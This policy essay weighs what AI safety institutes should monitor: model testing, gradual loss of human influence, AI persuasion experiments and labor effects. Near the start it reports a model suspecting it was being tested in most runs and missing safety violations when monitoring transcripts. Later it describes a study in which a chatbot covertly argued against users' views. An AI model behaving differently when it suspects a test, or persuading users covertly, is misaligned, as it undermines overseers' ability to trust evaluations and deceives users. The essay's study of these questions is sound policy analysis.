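The directors doubted that current safety techniques would work on more powerful systems, and wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They feared that AI would take over more of its own development just as people became less able to monitor it. Their institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed one reason for that fear. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when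 it could also see the written reasoning. People can't easily make up for such lapses by reading every transcript themselves. A German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), reports that staff at Anthropic read only about one in every 2,000 agent transcripts that an automated monitor flags.

De Zoete and Burnikell hedged their main conclusion, writing that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. According to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, experts who met in July 2025 disagreed about how far companies could automate AI research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down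 as well as speed up.

The passages these reports quote from the letter aren't about jobs, public opinion or people's dependence on AI. The directors also don't propose in those passages that the institute give up its monitoring team. The letter is good evidence that testing is urgent, but it doesn't settle what else the institute should do.

The institute's cyber tests are firmer evidence of how fast AI is improving than any forecast. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises a year's growth in task length from almost threefold to more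 than fivefold.

Tests go out of date at a similar pace. In April, Mythos still failed most attempts at a simulated corporate attack. By December 1, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest practice network the AI Security Institute had used. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy imitates a company network with an expert-reviewed security design, and its builders left no deliberate way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do. Testers now need a harder test, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

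Testers may also have to start earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. A check just before release would come too late for those risks. An institute that tested only models would still have a growing workload.

The case for keeping institutes to model testing is weakest in assuming that social changes can wait. If AI speeds up its own development, its effects on work and opinion will probably arrive sooner too. Researchers also can't go back for measurements they missed, so if they start tracking people's reliance on AI in 2029, they will have no 2026 figure for comparison. However, someone who uses a model to disable a power grid could do lasting damage within days, while governments usually have longer to respond to a change in employment. That difference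 justifies giving testing priority for staff and money, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a modest survey that takes no testers away from their work.

Burnham's response to the letter will take up some of the institute's time. He wants it to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15, and he is offering its expertise to other countries. Both jobs are likely to fall to the scarce staff who test models, so testing could suffer even if the institute did not study AI's effects on society.

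## The case for tracking society-wide loss of human influence

Even if a government tested every AI model thoroughly and approved only the obedient ones, its citizens could still lose most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this could happen to all of humanity, and called it gradual disempowerment. They thought the loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction. If they are right, somebody needs to monitor society as well as the models, and an AI safety institute is one candidate.

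### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues observe that states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without human work, taxes, attention and consent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

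Governments have a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. In a country that taxes all income at one rate, and where wages make up 60% of income, a bad policy that destroyed a tenth of wages would cut government revenue by 6% if other income held steady. If AI did most of the work and wages were only 10% of income, voters could still punish the government for the same policy, but its revenue would fall by only 1%.

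Governments also need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse an order or let a hated ruler fall. AI could take over much of their work, and better surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grow. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources, so it depends less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

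Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, and a company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer for a while even as their share of economic decisions shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving many unable to afford necessities.

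The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave much like Sydney.

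Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to defend in the others. A state could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their wages. But the state would no longer need those people, and they would depend on it for their income. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) complained that people keep shifting the problem from one area to another. They expect the state to fix the economy, culture to restrain the state, and economic or political measures to protect culture, though all three are coming to need people less at the same time.

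### Why obedient models are no protection

Suppose a welfare ministry replaces 5,000 caseworkers with an AI model. Testers find that the model applies the rules more accurately than the caseworkers did, protects private data and shuts down when told to. But the ministry has lost 5,000 people who could bend a cruel rule in a hard case, refuse to apply it or tell a newspaper about it. Testers who examined only the model would miss that loss, and if they rewarded obedience, they would count part of it as an improvement.

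One ministry doing this would make little difference, but it becomes dangerous if the courts, the police, the tax office and most large employers do the same, each for sensible reasons. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), gradual loss of control has no single responsible system or defining event. It would therefore have to be managed largely downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

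Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure the loss of human influence in each area. Their suggested measures include AI's share of the economy, the share of widely consumed content that humans make, and AI's role in making and applying law. They also want early warnings of losses in one area spreading to another. Only a few of their proposals, such as testing how well models persuade people or influence them emotionally, resemble what AI safety institutes already do. They call for help from economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, but don't name an institution to do the measuring.

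### Why an AI safety institute might do it

The institutes' main advantage is that they see what AI can do before its effects appear in official statistics. A labor survey can show that companies have replaced their accountants, but an institute may know a year earlier that a model can do most of an accountant's work. This early knowledge is especially important because the usual signs could be misleading. In one simple projection that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so an office that tracked only wages would report improvement until shortly before the collapse.

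An institute also has access to the people who would need the warning. The AI Security Institute describes itself as being "in the heart of the UK government", and since July it has belonged to the prime minister's department. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, helped develop training in advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich says some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that small gaps in oversight can add up to a gradual loss of visibility and control. He adds that AI already influences decisions in health care, welfare and taxation, often before anyone has formally approved its role.

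The British state would be a good place to start, since it is one of the three systems in the argument and the institute works inside it. Staff could record which decisions officials still make themselves, which they merely approve, and which they no longer see. The leaders of the AI Taskforce might not welcome a count of the decisions officials had given up, since their job is to spread AI across the public sector.

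Another reason to use a public body, according to Kulveit, is that few other people have much incentive to study the problem. He thinks it is not in AI companies' interest for their researchers to look closely at it. Academics struggle to win grants for work that crosses so many disciplines, and he guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. These were one frustrated author's impressions in early 2025. But if he is even roughly right, a government that wants this research will probably have to pay for it.

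Tracking society-wide loss of human influence fits well with the British institute's founding mission to "minimise surprise". Its staff might therefore notice a change early and get a minister to listen, though none of this shows that they would be good at social measurement.

### Complaints about the British remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute was already asking for a wider role in May 2024, nine months before UK AISI changed its name. Its *Safety first?* (2024) defined AI safety as protection from a range of harms, from single accidents to "structural and systemic" ones. After speaking to dozens of specialists, its researchers concluded that a model's safety can be judged only together with the setting in which people use the system and how it changes their behavior. The institute's fuller study that followed, *Under the radar?* (2024), includes social impact among the things that evaluations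 are supposed to help people understand.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to work with sector regulators and test AI products where people use them. It suggested, for example, studying Red Box, an AI tool the government was trying out, and its effects on the officials who used it. That is a much smaller project than tracking humanity's influence over its institutions, but a series of such studies across departments would show how often officials still exercised their own judgment, which is some of the evidence that Kulveit and colleagues want.

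Critics raised the subject again when UK AISI dropped bias from its work in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that moving from "safety" to "security" could be a dangerous narrowing, because "safety" covers harm in general while "security" usually implies an attacker. A body that looks for attackers could easily miss gradual disempowerment, which has none. So far, though, UK AISI's monitoring team has taken a broader view of security.

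In the most systematic criticism, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost rated six ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. He rated UK AISI as strained on legitimacy, which he defined as giving the people bound by a decision reasons they could accept. Ministers had created the institute without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months. He also wrote that they had excluded bias, discrimination and "broader societal harms" from its mandate, which raised the question of whose concerns the institute served.

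Rost is right about bias and discrimination, but he overstates the rest, because the monitoring team's priorities include other broad harms, such as emotional dependence on AI. He also made the ratings alone, and he acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them. His method, he adds, may miss problems such as job losses. His paper is useful evidence that ministers can change the institute's remit at any time, but it provides little evidence on whether the institute should track human influence.

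These critics wanted UK AISI to cover more, but none of them asked it to track people's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who proposed new duties for it in November 2026, don't ask for this either. The institute has come closest, by setting up its monitoring team. The case for this tracking therefore combines a theory that doesn't specify an institution with complaints from people who were mostly concerned about other harms. It may still be right, but nobody has yet had to work out the staffing, cost or legal basis.

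### Do institutions really depend on people that much?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that workers could lose their bargaining power but doubts that everyone would lose influence. If wages disappear, he argues, income still goes to people, because people own the capital. These owners could have AI systems invest for them, and as the main customers they would still shape culture. The leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control.

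On this view, it is more likely that a few people will gain enormous power or that AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users don't want. Davidson guesses that either outcome is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering all humans. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

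In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that owners keep their property only as long as a state protects it, so Davidson's answer depends even more on the state. He also thinks Davidson treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can change what the owners of capital want to buy. Finally, he argued that leaders often keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them.

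Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II lost his throne to a rival who had been invited to England, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. This is the better account of the history, and it looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. But Kulveit is still right on the narrower point that having the title and the palace doesn't prove someone is in charge.

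Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and leave out most of what people do about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would slow it down, such as mass movements, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A society that slid toward catastrophe without serious opposition would be very unusual.

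Jedlička's criticism is largely fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect competition to punish companies and countries that hold back, and they fear that AI-equipped police could make protest ineffective. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. If so, resistance is most likely to work early, when the loss of influence is still small and hard to see without measurement.

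The evidence from rentier states doesn't settle how much it matters that states depend on their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norway still taxes and employs its people, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their claim that human participation helps keep institutions responsive is plausible, but it is much less certain that institutions would abandon everyone without it, as they also claim.

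This disagreement does not much weaken the case for monitoring. If Davidson is right and power goes to a small group of owners and officials, most people still lose their influence, and much the same measurements would reveal it. If Jedlička is right, people who want to resist will need to know what is happening.

Davidson also argues that society can put off most of this work, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is a good reason to delay expensive remedies but not monitoring, since people can respond to a problem as it emerges only if someone is watching for it.

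Jedlička's paper suggests one risk in publishing such measurements. He points out that descriptions can help bring about what they describe, as when a rumor that a bank is failing causes depositors to empty it. An official index of declining human influence could persuade people to organize or convince them that they had already lost. An institute could reduce the risk of discouraging people by reporting specific changes that someone could reverse, such as the share of benefit decisions made without review by an official, rather than a single overall score.

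### Who would have to act on a warning?

Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI would lack legal powers even if it found a serious risk in a model. Rost gave the institute his lowest rating, failing, because it cannot correct or halt an AI system. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further in 2024, calling evaluation "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models or remove unsafe products from the market.

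That last judgment is too harsh, because developers have used the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards without any legal order. But there is a gap, and more people now want to close it. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when someone identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers over access to models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI.

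Such powers would help with a dangerous model but much less with gradual disempowerment, where there may be no dangerous model to stop. If AI had taken over too many decisions in government, the remedy might be to hire officials, change the law on appeals or slow down a ministry's automation. If wages were disappearing, the remedy might be a new tax or wider ownership of capital. Choosing among such remedies is the job of ministers and Parliament, and no AI safety institute should have the power to do it.

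Requiring the government to respond to findings would suit this problem better than a power to block. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government has to respond. Parliament could also require a response to a yearly report on human influence, whoever wrote it. Ministers could still reject the findings, but they would have to give their reasons in public. If the report found that people were losing influence, ministers would also need a way to act on it, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

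## The case for a limited extension to studies of persuasion and reliance

An institute could also supplement its model tests with experiments on people who use AI, and leave the study of other societal effects to others. The UK AI Security Institute drew a similar line in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 overview of two years of testing. The report's societal chapter covers effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

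The chapter covers political persuasion and information, emotional dependence, and the use of AI agents in critical sectors such as finance. The institute says it limited the scope to fit its expertise. Its researchers combine technical testing with analysis of real-world risks, so they can spot effects that follow closely from what models can do. The AI Security Institute's monitoring team had given a compatible reason that July, when it chose to focus on harms it could feasibly track and reduce.

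Persuasion is well suited to testing because it is closely tied to how a model behaves. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to an older or newer model, then compare how far their opinions move. Nobody can run that experiment on a country's wages, which also depend on employers, interest rates and taxes.

UK AISI drew this line for one publication, and its monitoring team is also interested in the labor market. Supporters of a limited extension would make the line permanent.

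### Persuasion in a single conversation

The largest of the institute's human studies appeared in *Science* the same month. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rate their agreement again. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, puts the number of people at just over 42,000 (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026), presumably because many took part more than once.

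The most advanced models moved opinion by about ten points in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about six points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about nine. When some participants were surveyed again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also studied what makes a model persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made models more persuasive by having them write at least twelve replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models. Giving the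 models personal information about the user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, beat a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points. But when the team checked 466,769 of the models' claims, it found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The institute adds in the Trends Report that the instruction to supply facts reduced accuracy most in the models that were most persuasive.

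This is good evidence for adding human studies to model tests. A model's size is a poor predictor of its persuasiveness, which a company could change with a routine update. Persuasiveness also varies between companies' models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. As a group, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

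The ten-point figure applies to policy issues, on which many people have no firm view. Opinions of famous politicians seem harder to move. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes. That is still about four times the average effect of the television-style advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland.

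### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI's persuasion score is easier to interpret alongside a human's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The project, from UK AISI and three universities, consisted of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

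The human side had every encouragement. It included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of these groups matched AI:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
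| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The debaters had written one reply of about 54 words every minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with about 12 when restricted.

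A messaging service might therefore remove AI's advantage over skilled people by limiting the length and speed of automated replies. AI could still do harm, because the restricted model was as persuasive as a coached champion.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the companies that build and run the models than on the audience.

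In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. People may behave differently when a decision costs them more than a pound.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policy issues, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants were given a new £1 bonus, their donations showed no lasting effect either. The typical conversation had taken 14 minutes of a paid volunteer's attention, more than persuaders outside an experiment usually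 get.

### Political information

In these experiments, researchers told the model to argue, but people who ask a chatbot about politics usually want information. UK AISI studied that use separately by surveying nearly 2,500 UK voters about the week before the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had researched election topics with one, which the institute estimates was 13% of eligible voters.

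UK AISI also ran randomized trials in which some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. Search is a sensible comparison because chatbots are replacing it for many people. The result is compatible with the loss of accuracy in the *Science* experiments, since a model is less likely to make inaccurate claims when answering a question than when instructed to persuade.

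The institute concluded that AI's growing persuasiveness had "not yet manifested" in more real-world belief in misinformation. That goes further than its evidence, because neither its survey nor its trials tracked the population's beliefs over time. The survey measured how many people used chatbots for politics, and the trials measured what people learned in a controlled setting. The institute did call the question open and acknowledged that other studies had reached different results.

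### Emotional support and advice

The institute's published evidence about reliance on AI is thinner. It surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight percent did so every week and 4% every day. The Trends Report's summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third".

These figures measure use, not dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot daily may be lonelier because of it, less lonely, or just lonely to begin with. The survey had no comparison group that could separate these possibilities. Four percent of the sample is also only about 80 people, too few to say much about how the heaviest users differ from one another.

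The institute came closer to measuring dependence by studying what happened when users lost access. It looked at an AI-companion forum with more than two million members. During one outage, posts rose to more than thirty times their usual hourly number, and many members described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. Studying an outage was clever, but it can't show how common such reactions are. People who join a forum about AI companions are probably more attached to them than most users, and those most upset by an outage have the most reason to post.

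A stronger study would randomly assign volunteers to a warm, companionable version of a model or a neutral one, follow them for a month or more, and then remove their access. UK AISI has run large randomized trials on emotional dependence, but the Trends Report does not include their results.

Other researchers have tested whether people act on AI's advice, with mixed results. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026). One group learned the recent inflation rate, another spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and their finances with an AI assistant, a third did both, and the last did neither. The assistant usually recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics barely changed. This could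 fairly be called reliance, because people acted on the advice without learning much that would help them judge it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

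The study had only 572 participants, or about 140 in each group. If the standard deviation of decisions was 35% of the prize, which is a guess, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The advisers also had a different job from the fundraisers in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiment, who were trying to get people to donate. Neither study is enough to conclude that people generally follow AI's advice or generally ignore it.

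### From one conversation to a country

To turn the effect of a conversation into a change in national opinion, an investigator needs three more quantities. One is exposure, the share of people who have such a conversation. Another is persistence, the share of the effect that survives until the day that matters. The last is the balance of opposing messages, since AI can argue for both sides. A simple estimate multiplies them all:

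national shift = effect of one conversation × exposure × persistence × balance

The balance is the share of conversations that argue for a position minus the share that argue against it. The following example covers a single policy one month after the conversations.

| Quantity | Value | Basis | National shift so far, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of one conversation | 12.9 points | Measured in the contest with debaters and canvassers | 12.9, if everyone had one |
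| Exposure | 13% | Share of UK voters who researched the 2024 election with chatbots | 1.7 |
| Persistence | 40% | Roughly what remained after a month in the *Science* experiments | 0.67 |
| Balance | 0.4 | Assumes that 70% of conversations argue for the policy and 30% against | 0.27 |

So an effect of almost 13 points shrinks to about a quarter of a point. Even that is too high, because it assumes that everyone who asked a chatbot about the election got a determined argument about this one policy. If only a tenth did, the shift would be 0.03 points.

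A pollster would struggle to detect a change as small as either figure. If opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points, two polls would each need about 170,000 respondents, or 2 × (2.8 × 28 / 0.27)², to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.27 points between them.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes each person has only one conversation. Nobody knows whether further conversations increase the effect or just renew it, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for research on this question.

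Exposure is the hardest quantity to measure, and probably the one that most limits AI persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to take part. Simon reports the team's estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is substantial, but much smaller than the low price of a chatbot conversation might suggest.

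The balance of messages people will hear is just as uncertain. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The same models could raise or lower belief in it, depending on their instructions, and a later correction reversed the increase. An effect that looks alarming in an experiment with one persuader may therefore disappear where people hear the other side. Whether they hear it depends on their country's media and politics, so testing a chatbot can't establish it.

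*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested much of this at once. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

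Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 isn't directly comparable with the 10 or 13 points in the other experiments, which measured average movement on a hundred-point scale. Assuming the same 28-point standard deviation as before, the open conversation would have moved the average on that scale by about ten points, very close to the *Science* result, and the covert chatbot would have moved it by about one.

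The open conversation gives some support to the laboratory findings, but the covert chatbot shows that little of that effect may reach people in ordinary use. The covert result depends on both how often the policy came up and how much each mention mattered. If people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, even a very persuasive one would have few chances to change their minds. With about a thousand people in each group, an effect this small is also hard to distinguish from none.

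Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. This reasoning is convincing for an assistant that waits for a user to raise a subject, but less so for a campaign that contacts voters first. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the November midterms, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

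A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close referendum if a company pushed all its users toward the same side. The experiment didn't test that. Its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so in a real electorate much of the persuasion would cancel out.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasion found in studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now get these models and the effects ought to be visible. He is right that nobody has shown a large effect, and a large one would be hard to miss. But ordinary polls couldn't detect a shift of a quarter of a percentage point, so the lack of a visible effect in them is weak evidence that AI has changed nothing.

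### How firm the boundary is

These results raise a problem for the boundary drawn in the Trends Report. Persuasion is closely tied to a model's abilities only while the experimenter controls who talks to the model and for how long. Outside the laboratory, the effect of persuasion depends on attention, habits and rival messages, and is about as diffuse as the economic effects that the institute left out. The boundary separates what an experiment can measure from what it can't, which is a reasonable limit for a technical body. But it doesn't separate effects on individuals from effects on society, and harms on either side of it can be serious.

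An institute that kept to this boundary could still produce useful findings, because many of them suggest changes a developer can make. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One advanced model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. An institute can take such results to a company without waiting for Parliament to act.

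The institute could also improve the weakest part of the calculation, the measure of exposure, at little cost. Each year it could survey a few thousand people about what they use chatbots for and how often. UK AISI has already run surveys of that size. A yearly survey would be a small step beyond studies of individual users, and anyone who wants the institute to interpret its own experiments should probably accept it.

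It is less clear that a government institute has to do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that government can study questions that might otherwise go unexamined, but Velez, Costello, Gorodnichenko and their coauthors did this kind of work outside a government institute. AISI's large persuasion experiments also used models already on the market, so university researchers with enough money could have run them. The cost isn't a great obstacle. Participants in the contest with debaters and canvassers earned about £12 an hour, so their time for almost 19,000 conversations of about 14 minutes would have cost roughly £53,000, not counting the human experts, the software and the researchers' salaries.

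The need for secrecy is a somewhat better reason for the institute to do this work. UK AISI doesn't share the transcripts of its persuasion experiments with outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The *Science* team did something similar when it used 56,283 conversations to train the model that picked the best replies. A government body with secure computers is a sensible place to keep such records, though withholding them also makes it harder for other researchers to check the work.

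The institute's strongest advantage is its access to models before release, including versions that don't refuse harmful requests. With those versions, it could test whether a model that normally declines to promote a conspiracy theory would be good at it if someone removed the refusals. If an update made a model much more persuasive, the institute could also warn the company before millions of people used it.

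Such a test need not take long. If opinions after a conversation vary by about 18 points once researchers allow for what people thought beforehand, around 1,300 conversations per model would be enough to detect a two-point difference between two models. An online panel could provide those within the few weeks that testers usually get. However, the developer would have to agree to let more than a thousand members of the public talk to an unannounced model.

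## The case for leaving employment effects to labor departments

A labor department can study employment without a developer's permission. American employers must report their workers' earnings every quarter to state agencies, which use the figures to run unemployment insurance, but they don't have to report anything to an AI safety institute. The states pass the earnings records to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to follow workers from one employer to the next.

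The records also go back to well before ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline for jobs and pay that a new monitoring program would lack. And a labor department can act on what it finds. In July 2025 the US Department of Labor listed the tasks it expected to take on under the government's new AI plan, including paying for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI and testing new routes into entry-level work. If an institute discovered that companies had stopped hiring beginners, it could only tell the department that runs those programs.

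### How the United States divided the work

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) adopted this division of labor. It asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on the labor market with data they already collected. A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department would lead the effort, publish recurring analyses of workers' experience as well as the number of jobs, and plan for both smaller and larger effects from AI. The plan gave the US center tasks concerning national security and foreign models.

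The administration asked NIST, the center's parent agency, to lead projects in fields such as health care and agriculture that would measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". This work is closer to testing a model than to counting jobs, so NIST is a sensible place for it.

The center could hardly afford to study the labor market anyway. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that the center needed at least $84 million a year to do all the work on advanced AI assigned to it in the plan, but the center had about $15 million.

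The Labor Department has been slow to launch its AI workforce hub. Deputy secretary Sonderling (2025) promised in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that the hub would launch in January 2026. In March, he said it would also hold the department's guidance on AI literacy, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. At the end of April, it still had not launched. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported that Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said the launch would come in "the coming months" and hoped the hub would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work".

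The Department of Labor's web page for the hub, *AI workforce hub*, names 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights, including LinkedIn, the job site Indeed, Walmart and several AI developers. The page describes what the hub will do but gives no findings. In August, Mary Beech (2026), who used to direct technology policy at the Labor Department, still wrote of the hub as something to come in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. As of December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan came out, the hub appears to have published no analysis of jobs or wages.

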